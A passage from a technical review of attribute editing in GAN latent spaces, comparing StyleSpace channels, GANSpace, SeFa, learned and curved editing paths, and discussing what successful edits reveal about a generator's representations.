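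This is good evidence that the ranking holds across architectures. It is weaker evidence for the method, because three of the researchers had written the StyleSpace paper and the team used the same kind of classifiers. Alaluf and colleagues also tried to score W+, again by combining unrelated codes, but gave up because the images were so unnatural that the classifiers were unreliable. This casts doubt on the earlier W+ comparison too.

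### From predicting an attribute to changing it

DCI measures how well a coordinate predicts attributes, but someone editing an image needs to know what changing the coordinate does. These are different questions in S. Moving $w$ along the direction $b_i$ raises channel $i$ but also alters most of the other channels. Changing channel $i$ alone is a different edit, and generally no movement in W can reproduce it.

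Features in language models can be highly disentangled without giving selective control. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then examined features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from two small language models. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. Most features predicted only one concept, so disentanglement was high. Yet when the researchers raised the feature most correlated with a concept, other concepts changed too. On average, the intended effect was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the size of the combined side effects, depending on the model and autoencoder.

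The features also did not interfere with one another. Changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Each feature had several effects of its own, which its correlations with the concepts had not revealed. StyleGAN's channels may each have fewer effects, but showing that requires editing them.

### Finding channels that change one region

Wu and colleagues first looked for channels that affect one part of the image. For each of 1,000 generated faces, they calculated how strongly every pixel responds to a small change in each channel, at a reduced resolution of 32 × 32. A segmentation network labelled the hair, mouth and other regions. They then measured the overlap between a channel $u$ and a region $c$ as

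$$\frac{|\{G_u > t\} \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}.$$

Here $M_c$ is the set of pixels in the region and $G_u$ is the map of responses. The threshold $t$ keeps the most responsive pixels, as many as there are in the region. Squaring the size in the denominator gives more weight to small regions, where a close overlap is less likely to happen by chance.

A channel counted as local if one region had the highest overlap in most of the images and no other region did so more than half as often. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31%) were local. Clothes accounted for 35% of these, hair for 21% and eyes for only 1.4%. The share of local channels was lower in the car model (15%) and the bedroom model (8%). None of the 3,040 channels in the colour-conversion blocks was local. Changing them altered colours across the image but left shapes the same.

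Some local channels were very specific. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. In the bedroom model, one channel turned on a lamp.

However, a local channel may not have a clear meaning. Wu and colleagues inspected the channels with the highest overlap in each of nine regions of the face and counted those that seemed meaningful to them. They accepted 37 of the 45 channels in the top five for their region, but only 103 of the 180 in the top 20. Eyebrows had the most, with 19 of the top 20, while eyes and ears had six each. The researchers describe these counts as subjective and note that several channels may control nearly the same thing, such as the size of the lips.

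### Finding channels for named attributes

To find a channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues compared the styles of grey-haired faces with those of generated faces in general. They expressed each channel's difference from the general average in standard deviations, and ranked channels by

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u},$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference among the examples. A channel ranks high if its values in the examples are both unusual and consistent.

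They dropped five of the 31 attributes in the DCI test, two as too subjective and three as neutral or intermediate, such as a slightly open mouth. They ranked the channels for each of the remaining 26 attributes with 1,000 examples and inspected the top 30 by hand. They found at least one single-channel control for 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick, glasses and gender, and none for the other 10. The highest-ranked channel worked for 14 of the 16.

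Completeness was less common than these figures suggest. Ten attributes had exactly one channel, but glasses had four, wavy hair had five and bangs had eight. Wu and colleagues say that each channel for a hair attribute produces a different style, so "bangs" may be too broad a label for one control. Some channels also controlled two attributes. For example, channel 479 in layer 12 was the top control for both black and blond hair, presumably in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues describe the earring channel as entangled with gender, although it is among the 16 successes.

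The 10 failures do not prove that no suitable channel exists, because the search for local channels had already found controls for arched and bushy eyebrows, both of which are among the failures. Being young is different because no single channel changed wrinkles, glasses and grey hair together. Each had its own channel, so making a face convincingly older requires changing several channels at once.

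The method needs far fewer examples than InterFaceGAN. In a test with smiling, sideburns and grey hair, 20 images were enough to put a working channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only channels local to the relevant part of the face. But an unbalanced sample can distort $\theta_u$, just as it can distort an average of codes. If most of the grey-haired people in the sample wear glasses, a glasses channel can rank high. The researchers had to catch such mistakes by hand, relying on their own judgement of whether an edit was disentangled.

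### Attribute Dependency

To measure side effects, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency. They edited each image until the classifier's score for the target attribute had changed by a fixed amount, then measured how much the other scores had moved:

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \ne t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the target, $k$ is the number of other attributes, and $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the classifier's raw score for attribute $i$, before it is converted to a probability. Dividing by $\sigma(l_i)$, the standard deviation of that score across generated images, puts all attributes on a common scale. The published formula lacks the absolute value signs, but without them increases and decreases would cancel. A second version, max-AD, keeps only the largest change in each image. This is useful because an average over 30 attributes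 can hide one serious side effect. If one attribute changes by a full standard deviation and the other 29 don't change, mean-AD is only 0.03.

Step sizes mean different things in different methods, but fixing the change in the target makes the methods comparable. Wu and colleagues compared single channels with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, which finds vectors without labels, on gender, grey hair and lipstick. They used the same 3,000 images for each method and tested changes of up to one standard deviation. Single channels had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every strength, and the lowest max-AD. They also changed the person's identity least, as measured by a face recognition network.

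This is strong evidence that these channels have smaller side effects than the vectors they were compared with. But all three attributes are among the 16 with a known channel, so the comparison does not cover age or the other attributes that lack one.

Bias in the classifiers is a further weakness. Wu and colleagues found that the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, and that the grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. The researchers used changes in the raw score because these tracked the visible change better than the yes-or-no answer did. The scores are still biased, so an edit that changes only the lips may register as a change of gender.

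Changing only the random noise inputs hardly affects how a face looks, but it also shifted the classifier scores. Wu and colleagues measured this shift as a baseline for telling real side effects from noise.

### Later tests of the channels

In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested single channels on other attributes. They tried to raise the target score of 3,000 faces by one standard deviation and counted the edits that succeeded and still looked realistic. They also measured the share of the pixel change, as squared error, that fell inside the intended region.

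| Edit | Method | Success rate | Change inside the region | Mean-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | InterFaceGAN in W | 95% | 69% | 0.25 |
| Bangs | Single channel | 78% | 77% | 0.25 |
| Bushy eyebrows | InterFaceGAN in W | 96% | 5% | 0.21 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Single channel | 84% | 31% | 0.11 |
| Black hair | InterFaceGAN in W | 93% | 52% | 0.23 |
| Black hair | Single channel | 58% | 78% | 0.16 |

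Single-channel edits kept more of the change in the intended region, but they failed more often. For bangs, their side effects were no smaller than InterFaceGAN's. Wang and colleagues found many of the edits incomplete. For instance, one channel could add only part of a goatee. They got better results by changing a few channels in one layer together and adjusting the feature maps that those channels scale. This raised the success rate for black hair to 84% and lowered mean-AD to 0.14.

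Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, searched for channels by calculating which ones most affect a classifier's output. They found the same top channels for lipstick and smiling as Wu and colleagues had found with a different method, which suggests that these controls do not depend on the search method. They also report a channel for "young", but it smooths wrinkles and leaves the hair and eyebrows unchanged, so it doesn't contradict the earlier failure to find a single control for age.

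Yan and colleagues' comparison with StyleSpace is less convincing. They divide the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes, and report a ratio of 8.42 for their smiling channel and 2.46 for StyleSpace's. Both papers list the same channel, number 501 in layer 6, so the ratios should have been equal. They also say that StyleSpace has no usable channel for glasses, but Wu and colleagues list four, two of which are also in Yan's list. The comparison probably used channels other than the published ones.

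#### What other people see in the channels

Wu and colleagues judged for themselves what their channels meant. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a study on explaining image classifiers, tested channels found by StyleSpace's method with other observers. Participants saw animations of one channel changing two different faces, then picked which of two further animations showed the same channel. For the six channels that the method ranked highest, they answered correctly 78% of the time for gender, 85% for age and 65% for cats versus dogs, where guessing would give 50%. Other participants described the change in a few words, and they all used the same word for fewer than half of the channels.

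The study's own method did better, with 93% to 98% correct on the same three tasks. It trains the generator together with the classifier it is meant to explain, and selects channels by changing each one and measuring the effect on the classifier. The study took its StyleSpace channels straight from the ranking without checking them by hand, so the result shows the limits of the ranking more than those of the 16 checked controls.

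A second experiment tested how channels are selected separately from how the generator is trained. Changing up to ten of the channels that StyleSpace's method ranked highest reversed a gender classifier's decision for only 14.3% of images. Changing channels selected by their effect on the classifier reversed it for 82.7%, even in a generator trained without that classifier. For age, the figures were 16.9% and 93.0%. S therefore contained channels that strongly affected each decision, but comparing averages often failed to find them. As in the language models, the coordinates that best indicate an attribute are not necessarily the ones that change it most.

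### Reconstructing and editing photographs

The freedom to set each channel separately also affects inversion. Wu and colleagues searched for codes that reproduced real photographs, once in W, once in W+ and once in S. Direct optimisation gave the closest match in S and the poorest in W. When they applied the same edits to all three codes, the order was reversed, with the W edits looking the most natural and the S edits showing obvious artefacts. Their evidence for both rankings is a set of example images.

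S reproduces photographs more closely than W+ despite having slightly fewer numbers, because W+ can't set all the channels independently. In the early layers, one code of 512 numbers often has to control 1,024 channels. In the last layers, there are so few channels that most of the 512 numbers are redundant. Adding up these limits across layers shows that W+ can reach at most 7,040 of S's 9,088 dimensions.

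As in W+, the extra freedom lets the optimiser match a photograph with a combination of styles that never occurred in the generator's training, and a channel that normally adds a smile may then do something else. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by training an encoder to predict a code in S, then refining the code with 50 steps of optimisation instead of the usual few thousand. The predicted code lay closer to the codes of ordinary images, and the short refinement removed most of the blur without moving the code far. In their examples, the single-channel edits then worked on photographs without visible artefacts.

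## Vectors found without labels, and curved paths

InterFaceGAN needs a glasses classifier to find a glasses vector, and the search for single channels needs examples of people with glasses. Neither method can find a feature that nobody thought to look for. In 2020, several groups tried to find meaningful vectors without naming attributes in advance. They chose directions by a mathematical criterion, then looked at how each one changed the images.

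### Principal components of the codes

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, they drew a million random codes, passed them through the mapping network, and computed the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the resulting W codes. The first eigenvector is

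$$n_1 = \arg\max_{\|n\|=1} \; n^\top \Sigma\, n,$$

the direction along which the codes have the greatest variance. Each later one has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to those before it. The calculation takes about two minutes. It would find nothing in Z, where the variance is the same in every direction.

BigGAN has no mapping network, so the researchers ran PCA on the activations of the generator's first layer. They then used regression to find the vector in Z that goes with each component $k$:

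$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \left\|u\,x_{jk} - z_j\right\|^2$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the position of sample $j$ along component $k$.

When the components were ordered by variance, only about the first 20 changed the layout or viewpoint much in any of the models explored. With StyleGAN2's cats, randomising the positions along the first eight components changed the pose and camera angle but left the cat's appearance roughly the same. Doing the same with eight random directions changed almost nothing.

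A single component often changed several features at once. For faces, the second component changed both head rotation and gender. Applying it only to the first three layers produced a fairly pure rotation, and applying the eleventh component only to two middle layers changed hair colour. Härkönen and colleagues found these edits by hand, using sliders and a choice of layers, and named them themselves. Eighteen layers allow 171 ranges of consecutive layers, so 512 components give about 87,000 possible edits. Someone looking for a hair-colour control has a good chance of finding one among so many, so finding one is only weak evidence that the components themselves are meaningful.

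PCA does not necessarily separate features that people consider separate. In the earlier example, W has one coordinate for age and one for glasses, with a correlation of 0.5. If both have the same variance, the principal components are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Moving along the first ages the face and adds glasses, even though this generator can change either feature alone.

### Eigenvectors of the generator's weights

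Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced SeFa (semantic factorization), which doesn't need any samples. The first step in most generators is an affine map, $y = Az + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ therefore changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$, whatever the starting image. SeFa looks for the unit vectors that make this change largest:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\|n\|=1} \|An\|^2$$

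Setting the derivative of $n^\top A^\top A n - \lambda(n^\top n - 1)$ to zero gives $A^\top A n = \lambda n$. The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, and SeFa keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. For StyleGAN, $A$ stacks the matrices that turn $w$ into styles in the chosen layers. The calculation takes less than a second.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on latent codes. The two methods are even closer in BigGAN's first layer. If $z$ is Gaussian, the layer's output $y$ has covariance $AA^\top$, where $A$ is the layer's weight matrix, and regressing the principal components of $y$ back to Z gives the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$. GANSpace therefore uses a million samples to estimate directions that SeFa would compute directly from the weights.

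In StyleGAN's W, GANSpace and SeFa can disagree because both rankings depend partly on how training happened to scale W. Suppose that age has its own coordinate. Doubling that coordinate and halving the weights that multiply it leaves every image unchanged. But the variance along the age direction, which GANSpace uses to rank it, becomes four times as large, while SeFa's $\|An\|^2$ falls to a quarter. SeFa also doesn't account for the later layers, which may amplify a small change in $y$ or suppress a large one.

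Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on Progressive GAN. The pose vectors were about equally strong, raising the pose score by 0.51 and 0.53. SeFa's gender vector raised the gender score by 0.55 but also the age score by 0.46. This gender vector was also the closest match Shen and Zhou found for glasses, but it raised the glasses score by only 0.09, compared with 0.24 for InterFaceGAN's glasses vector. Glasses are easy for people to notice, but Shen and Zhou explain that the variation is too small to rank highly under SeFa's criterion.

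They also asked ten people to judge the top 50 vectors from different groups of layers. In the later layers of the car generator, 34 vectors changed the images noticeably and 22 made sense to the judges. For street scenes, the counts were 36 and 15. (The printed caption assigns the two counts the other way round, but a vector can hardly be meaningful without a visible effect.)

### Vectors that a network can tell apart

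Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained the vectors instead of calculating them. Their method keeps the generator fixed and learns a matrix $A$ with one vector in each of its $K$ columns. It also trains a second network, the reconstructor, to recognise which vector produced a given change. A training step works like this:

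1. Draw a code $z$, a column number $k$ and a signed step $\varepsilon$ between $-6$ and $6$.
2. Generate one image from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon a_k$, where $a_k$ is column $k$.
3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which estimates the column as $\hat{k}$ and the step as $\hat{\varepsilon}$.
4. Update both the vectors and the reconstructor to reduce the error:

$$\min_{A,R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\left[L_{\text{cl}}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|\right]$$

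The classification loss $L_{\text{cl}}$ favours vectors whose effects are easy to tell apart. Without the second term, some vectors turned every image into the same one, an effect that is easy to recognise but useless. Long vectors had a similar effect, so Voynov and Babenko fixed the length of each column at 1 and, for some generators, required the columns to be perpendicular.

They evaluated the vectors by the reconstructor's accuracy and by asking eleven people with experience in machine learning or computer vision to look at examples. A vector counted as interpretable if it worked consistently and affected a single, easily understood factor.

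| Images | Recognised, random vectors | Recognised, trained vectors | Interpretable, random vectors | Interpretable, trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 88% | 6% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% | 99% | 0% | 26% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 60% | 90% | 29% | 30% |
| ImageNet objects (BigGAN) | 76% | 85% | 19% | 69% |

Training clearly helped for digits and anime faces. On CelebA-HQ, it made the vectors much easier to recognise but no more interpretable. Vectors can be easy to tell apart even when each mixes two features. For example, a network can easily distinguish the effects of a vector for "older and smiling" from those of one for "older and less smiling". The gain for BigGAN also looks smaller when compared with its untrained coordinate axes, 66% of which people judged interpretable. That share is probably so high because this version of BigGAN sends different coordinates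 to different layers.

The method found a vector in BigGAN that turned the background white and left the object in place, a useful control that nobody had specified. Voynov and Babenko used the resulting image pairs to train a network to separate objects from backgrounds in photographs. This network performed competitively with methods that used similar labels.

### What the images alone cannot settle

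A theorem limits what any method can learn about features without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered a code $z$ with at least two independent coordinates. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ with two properties:

- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
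- Almost everywhere, every coordinate of $f(z)$ changes when any single coordinate of $z$ does.

For a Gaussian code, a rotation that mixes all the coordinates is enough. For other distributions, one can transform each coordinate into a Gaussian, rotate, and transform back.

Suppose that a generator $G$ has one coordinate for each true factor. The generator $G \circ f^{-1}$, with $f(z)$ as its code, produces the same images equally often, but its coordinates are completely entangled with the factors. No method can determine from the images alone which generator made them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled factors requires assumptions about both the model and the data, but they don't claim that it is impossible in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, not GANs, on seven datasets with known factors. The random seed and the settings seemed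 to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

GANSpace, SeFa and Voynov and Babenko's method start from a finished generator, so training has already fixed one of the equivalent codes, but they still need a criterion for choosing directions. GANSpace assumes that meaningful features lie at right angles in W and differ in how widely the codes spread along them. SeFa makes the corresponding assumption about how strongly the first weights respond. Voynov and Babenko's method counts as a feature any change that a straight vector produces and a particular network can recognise from two images. None of these criteria refers to human concepts. A person supplies those at the end by looking at the results, keeping the useful ones and naming them, which is a form of supervision.

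The same reasoning applies to GANSpace's finding that StyleGAN2's principal coordinates are nearly independent, sharing at most 0.3 bits of information when each has an entropy of about 7 to 9 bits. The coordinates are also close to Gaussian, with no separate clusters for faces with and without glasses. If they were exactly Gaussian and independent, rescaling them to equal variance and rotating them in any way would produce another set of independent coordinates, so independence is weak evidence that these are the right axes.

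### Vectors with the wrong name

A vector's name can be wrong. Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, tested this on a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. They moved 1,000 codes 20 steps each way along each vector and used separate networks to score seven attributes at every step. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the step number and rescaled the seven correlations to add up to 1.

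| Vector's name | Method | Named attribute | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | GANSpace | 0.63 | race, 0.13 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.74 | age, 0.11 |
| Rotation | GANSpace | 0.76 | gender, 0.11 |
| Rotation | SeFa | 0.51 | gender, 0.30 |
| Smile | GANSpace | 0.005 | age, 0.53 |
| Smile | SeFa | 0.46 | gender, 0.26 |
| Age | SeFa | 0.25 | gender, 0.48 |

GANSpace's "smile" vector correlated mostly with age and hardly at all with smiling, and SeFa's "age" vector correlated more with gender than with age. The vectors for gender and rotation matched their names much better, as we would expect from methods that favour large variations.

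These figures measure how steadily a score changes rather than how much, so a small, steady change counts as much as a large one. A smile that widens and then fades along the path would have a correlation near zero. The paths were also long, and in a separate test GANSpace's smile vector kept 0.94 of the identity score over the shortest shifts but only 0.29 over the longest, so the name "smile" may fit better near the starting face.

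Vali and Bäckström's method fits a chain of straight segments through the W codes. Neighbouring points on the chain give similar faces, so a person can look along it for a segment where, for example, only the smile changes, and use that segment as a vector. Their smile vector scored 0.40 for smiling and 0.31 for gender, slightly worse than SeFa's, but their gender vector reached 0.87. The method doesn't force vectors to be perpendicular, but a person still has to choose them.

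Mixed vectors are also a practical problem for newer work. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) studies multimodal language models using image controls that need clear meanings. It uses named controls for a diffusion model instead of GANSpace, noting that many of GANSpace's directions remain entangled.

### Distance on a curved surface

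All these methods apply the same vector to every image. This assumes that the path is straight and that the same direction works from every starting point. Härkönen and colleagues found exceptions to the second assumption. Their wrinkle vector aged adults but hardly affected children, and their make-up vector did little to male faces. Their head-rotation vector worked on every face they tried.

Geometry gives a more general way to describe how directions depend on the starting point. As the code varies, the generator's images trace out a surface in the space of all possible images. The latent space is like a flat map of that surface, with a scale that varies with position and direction. The Jacobian $J$ determines the scale. A small step $\delta$ changes the pixels by a squared distance of $\delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta$, which is PPL's expression without the LPIPS matrix. A path's length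 in the image space is the sum of the distances of many small steps along it.

A geodesic is a path on which every sufficiently short piece is the shortest route between its two ends. On a globe, the geodesics are great circles, which usually look curved on a flat map. The shortest route between two codes is always a geodesic. Laine's optimised interpolations approximated such routes using VGG-19 features instead of pixels. If $J^\top J$ were the same everywhere, all geodesics would be straight lines in the latent space. The length-preserving penalty in StyleGAN2 encourages this uniformity.

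But a geodesic is not necessarily a good edit, because it minimises the total change in the image without holding any attribute fixed. In the earlier example, age is the angle around a centre and smiling is the distance from it. Turning by 90 degrees at a distance of 1 changes only age and follows an arc of length 1.57. If visible change matches ordinary distance on this plane, the geodesic between the same endpoints is a straight line of length 1.41, but smiling falls from 1 to 0.71 at its midpoint.

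### Evidence for curved and image-specific paths

#### Recalculating the direction at each step

*Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, by Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, builds paths from small steps that change one set of features while keeping another nearly fixed. If $J_c$ and $J_f$ are the Jacobians of the features to change and to keep, each step $\delta$ should make $\|J_c\,\delta\|$ large while $\|J_f\,\delta\|$ stays near zero. The method first finds the directions that barely affect the features to be kept. Among these, it picks the eigenvectors of $J_c^\top J_c$ with the largest eigenvalues. This resembles SeFa, but it uses the whole generator and the current image instead of one fixed weight matrix.

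They tried to change hairstyles or facial geometry in StyleGAN2 while preserving the person's identity, which they measured using the 512 numbers that a face recognition network produces. Across 50 starting faces, they compared a straight path with one that recalculated the direction at every step. The recalculated path preserved identity better and changed the hair or geometry just as much. This is good evidence for curvature because both paths started with the same method and the same first direction.

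The advantage did not carry over to the simpler attributes of age, pose, smile and gender. For these, ordinary hyperplane vectors did about as well in the examples and failed less often, especially for gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that such attributes often have almost no local slope. Far from the gender boundary, a small step hardly changes how masculine a face looks, so the Jacobian gives little guidance, but a hyperplane fitted to thousands of codes still gives a direction.

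#### Learned curves

In *WarpedGANSpace*, Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2022) extended Voynov and Babenko's method from vectors to curves. They replaced each vector with a function made of smooth bumps,

$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\beta_i\|z - s_i\|^2},$$

and moved the code in small steps along the gradient of $f$, like a walker going straight uphill. Training adjusts the bumps' positions $s_i$, heights $\alpha_i$ and widths, which depend on $\beta_i$. The bumps come in pairs of opposite height. When they are very wide, the gradient is almost constant and the path is a straight line, so the original method is a special case.

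For each method, the researchers selected the path that correlated most with each attribute in Progressive GAN. They then compared paths of equal length starting from 100 latent codes. The first three numeric columns give the attribute's share of the total correlation, and the last three give the range over which the attribute changed.

| Attribute | Share, curved | Share, Voynov and Babenko | Share, GANSpace | Range, curved | Range, Voynov and Babenko | Range, GANSpace |
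|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the head | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 43.7° | 18.9° | 17.7° |
| Tilting it up or down | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 22.5° | 8.3° | 7.5° |
| Smile | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Race | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Hair | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The curved paths turned the head more than twice as far, but their advantage in isolating an attribute was smaller, and for race they changed the score least. A bigger change over the same distance isn't necessarily a cleaner one, since a longer step along a straight vector might produce it too. Tzelepis and colleagues report that longer straight paths damaged the images sooner, but their evidence for this is a set of examples. The comparison also doesn't isolate curvature, because each method found its own paths. A fairer test would compare each learned curve with a straight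 line that starts from the same code in the same direction.

#### Straightening the space with labels

Another approach is to remap the latent space so that straight lines work better there. Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space*, trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network $T$, to map W+ to a new space. The training had two goals: linear classifiers should separate CelebA's attributes in the new space, and distances between codes should match the difference between the images' VGG16 features. An edit then follows

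$$w' = T^{-1}(T(w) + \alpha n).$$

The path is straight in the new space, but the inverse map generally turns it into a curve in W+ that depends on the starting image.

On encoded photographs, the average accuracy of linear classifiers over 40 attributes rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, and accuracy on the worst attribute rose from 63.5% to 82.2%. DCI disentanglement rose from 0.59 to 0.75. In a test of which of two faces was closer to a third, the distance between codes gave the same answer as VGG16 83% of the time, up from 58%. VGG16 was also the training target, so this last result doesn't show agreement with people.

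The examples also showed fewer side effects. Adding make-up to a man's face tended to make it female in W+, but less so in the new space. Matching distances, however, had a negligible effect on the edits. The attribute training alone wasn't enough, and good results also required a penalty for changing the person's identity. The results from Shukor and colleagues give some support to the view that curved attribute boundaries matter for editing, but little to the view that matching visual distance does.

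#### Following a classifier's gradient

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, trained a small neural network to predict an attribute from the latent code. At each step, they moved the code along the gradient of the network's output, so the direction could differ between faces and along the path. Thirty labelled examples per class were enough to train the network. One network can handle an attribute with several values, so it can shift a car of any colour towards red without a separate vector for each pair of colours.

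To reduce side effects, Chen, Jiang and colleagues set to zero the 50 to 250 coordinates of the gradient that most affected another attribute's classifier, such as the one for glasses during an age edit. This relies on W's coordinates having some individual meaning, since mixing them would change which ones the method removes. In the published examples, the method changed age and gender more visibly than single StyleSpace channels did, with fewer side effects than InterFaceGAN. Examples chosen for display are weaker evidence than the measured comparison of straight and recalculated paths in Rayleigh EigenDirections, and the method differs from InterFaceGAN in more than its use of curved paths.

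### Short moves and the cost of curvature

For a short enough move, a straight path is a good approximation to any smooth one. If the ideal path from a code is $\gamma(t)$, then

$$\gamma(t) = \gamma(0) + t\,\gamma'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,\gamma''(0) + \dots$$

The error of the straight path begins with the $t^2$ term, so halving the move cuts the error to about a quarter. The results for pose, smile and age suggest that a shared vector often works, though this scaling doesn't guarantee that the same initial direction suits every face. The useful range also varies between components. Härkönen and colleagues found that their first ten or so components gave realistic images up to about 2 standard deviations from the centre, while a later component for face roundness worked up to 20.

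Straight vectors are also easier to interpret. A single list of 512 numbers describes the edit for every image, and researchers can compare two attributes by the angle between their vectors or remove one from the other by projection. The order of edits doesn't matter, because $w + n_1 + n_2 = w + n_2 + n_1$. With curved paths, the first edit moves the code to a point where the second may have a different direction, so ageing a face and then turning it can give a different result from turning it first.

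Recalculating the direction is also slow. Computing a Jacobian in W requires generating 513 images, which took Balakrishnan and colleagues 15 to 50 seconds per step for faces, although they could have run much of this in parallel.

A learned remapping such as Shukor and colleagues' makes the path simple again, but moves the complexity into $T$. A flexible enough invertible network could straighten a very crooked boundary, so finding that age changes along a straight line in the new space is weak evidence about how the generator arranges age, unless $T$ is simple enough to understand.

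## What a successful edit shows about the model's representation

Researchers often treat a working attribute vector as evidence of what a generator has learned. For smiling, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A classifier measures whether a generated face smiles.
2. A hyperplane separates the codes of smiling faces from the rest.
3. Moving a code across the hyperplane adds or removes a smile.
4. Therefore, the model represents smiling along the hyperplane's normal vector.

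A successful edit is good evidence that the model represents smiling in a weak sense, meaning only that the smile in the image depends on the code's position along the vector. It provides little evidence for the stronger claim that the generator computes an internal quantity for smiling, which its later layers use to draw the mouth and cheeks.

### An edit is an experiment

The best argument for inferring something about the model's representation from a successful edit is that the latent code is the generator's input. Many studies of neural networks rely on a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information. For example, a network that identifies dog breeds may carry traces of the background through several layers that don't affect its answer. An edit avoids this problem. The researcher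 changes the code, keeps the noise inputs fixed and generates a second image, so the change must have caused any difference between the two images.

In Z, even the fitted hyperplane has some causal meaning. The codes are drawn at random, so no hidden factor can influence both the code and the image, just as random assignment in a medical trial stops a patient's health from influencing who gets the drug. The coordinates are also independent, which is why, by Stein's identity, the slope of the best linear fit to a score equals the average effect of a small move.

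W lacks this second safeguard because its coordinates can be correlated, so a coordinate may predict glasses without controlling them. Whether a vector in W separates codes and whether it changes images therefore need separate tests. For example, moving along the age vector that Shen and colleagues fitted in W added glasses, even though that vector was almost perpendicular to the glasses vector.

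The classifier's labels determine which attribute the vector represents, so if the classifier labels raised cheeks as a smile, an edit that only raises the cheeks will count as a success. The result also holds only for moves of the length tested, because longer ones leave the region sampled during training.

### Many vectors give the same edit

Even a perfect edit doesn't single out one vector. Suppose the smile score is exactly $n \cdot z$, and let $u$ be a vector of length 1, perpendicular to $n$, that makes faces older. Consider

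$$v_1 = \frac{n+u}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{n-u}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Moving along either of two perpendicular vectors raises the smile score by 0.71 per unit, but one also ages the face and the other makes it younger. A researcher who measured only smiling would accept both. In 512 dimensions, the vectors that change a linear score by a given amount form a 511-dimensional hyperplane.

The normal vector gives the largest change in the score per unit of distance, but distance depends on how W's coordinates are scaled. That scale is arbitrary, as the comparison of GANSpace with SeFa showed. Suppose the smile score is $w_1 + w_2$, so the normal vector changes both coordinates equally. If we replace the first coordinate with $w_1' = 2w_1$, the same score becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1' + w_2$. An edit along the new normal vector changes $w_1'$ half as much as $w_2$, so it changes the original $w_1$ only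 a quarter as much as $w_2$.

After the rescaling, the hyperplane still divides the faces in the same way, but the edit perpendicular to it is different. So in W, the division between smiling and unsmiling codes is a property of the generator, but the normal vector also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Z doesn't have this problem because its fixed Gaussian distribution rules out this rescaling.

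### Effects without an internal quantity

A successful edit also doesn't show how the generator produces the change. If a generator stored a finished picture for every small cell of the latent space, with older faces towards one side, moving a code to that side would age the face, even though no part of the generator computed age or used it to draw wrinkles. Real generators are far too small to work this way, but an edit alone can't rule it out.

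Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, ask a similar question about diffusion models: do their internal representations match the true concepts behind the data, or do they merely work well for generating images? Their standard for a match is that each learned variable $\hat{Z}_i$ depends on exactly one true variable,

$$\hat{Z}_i = h_i(Z_{\pi(i)}),$$

where $\pi$ reorders the variables and each $h_i$ is invertible. Successful edits can't establish this. In the earlier example where two coordinates held the sum and the difference of smile and age, each feature could change on its own, yet neither coordinate meets the standard. Kong and colleagues prove that a model can meet it under certain conditions, including sparse connections between concepts. They justify sparsity by assuming that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, which no edit tests.

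### Switching units off and on

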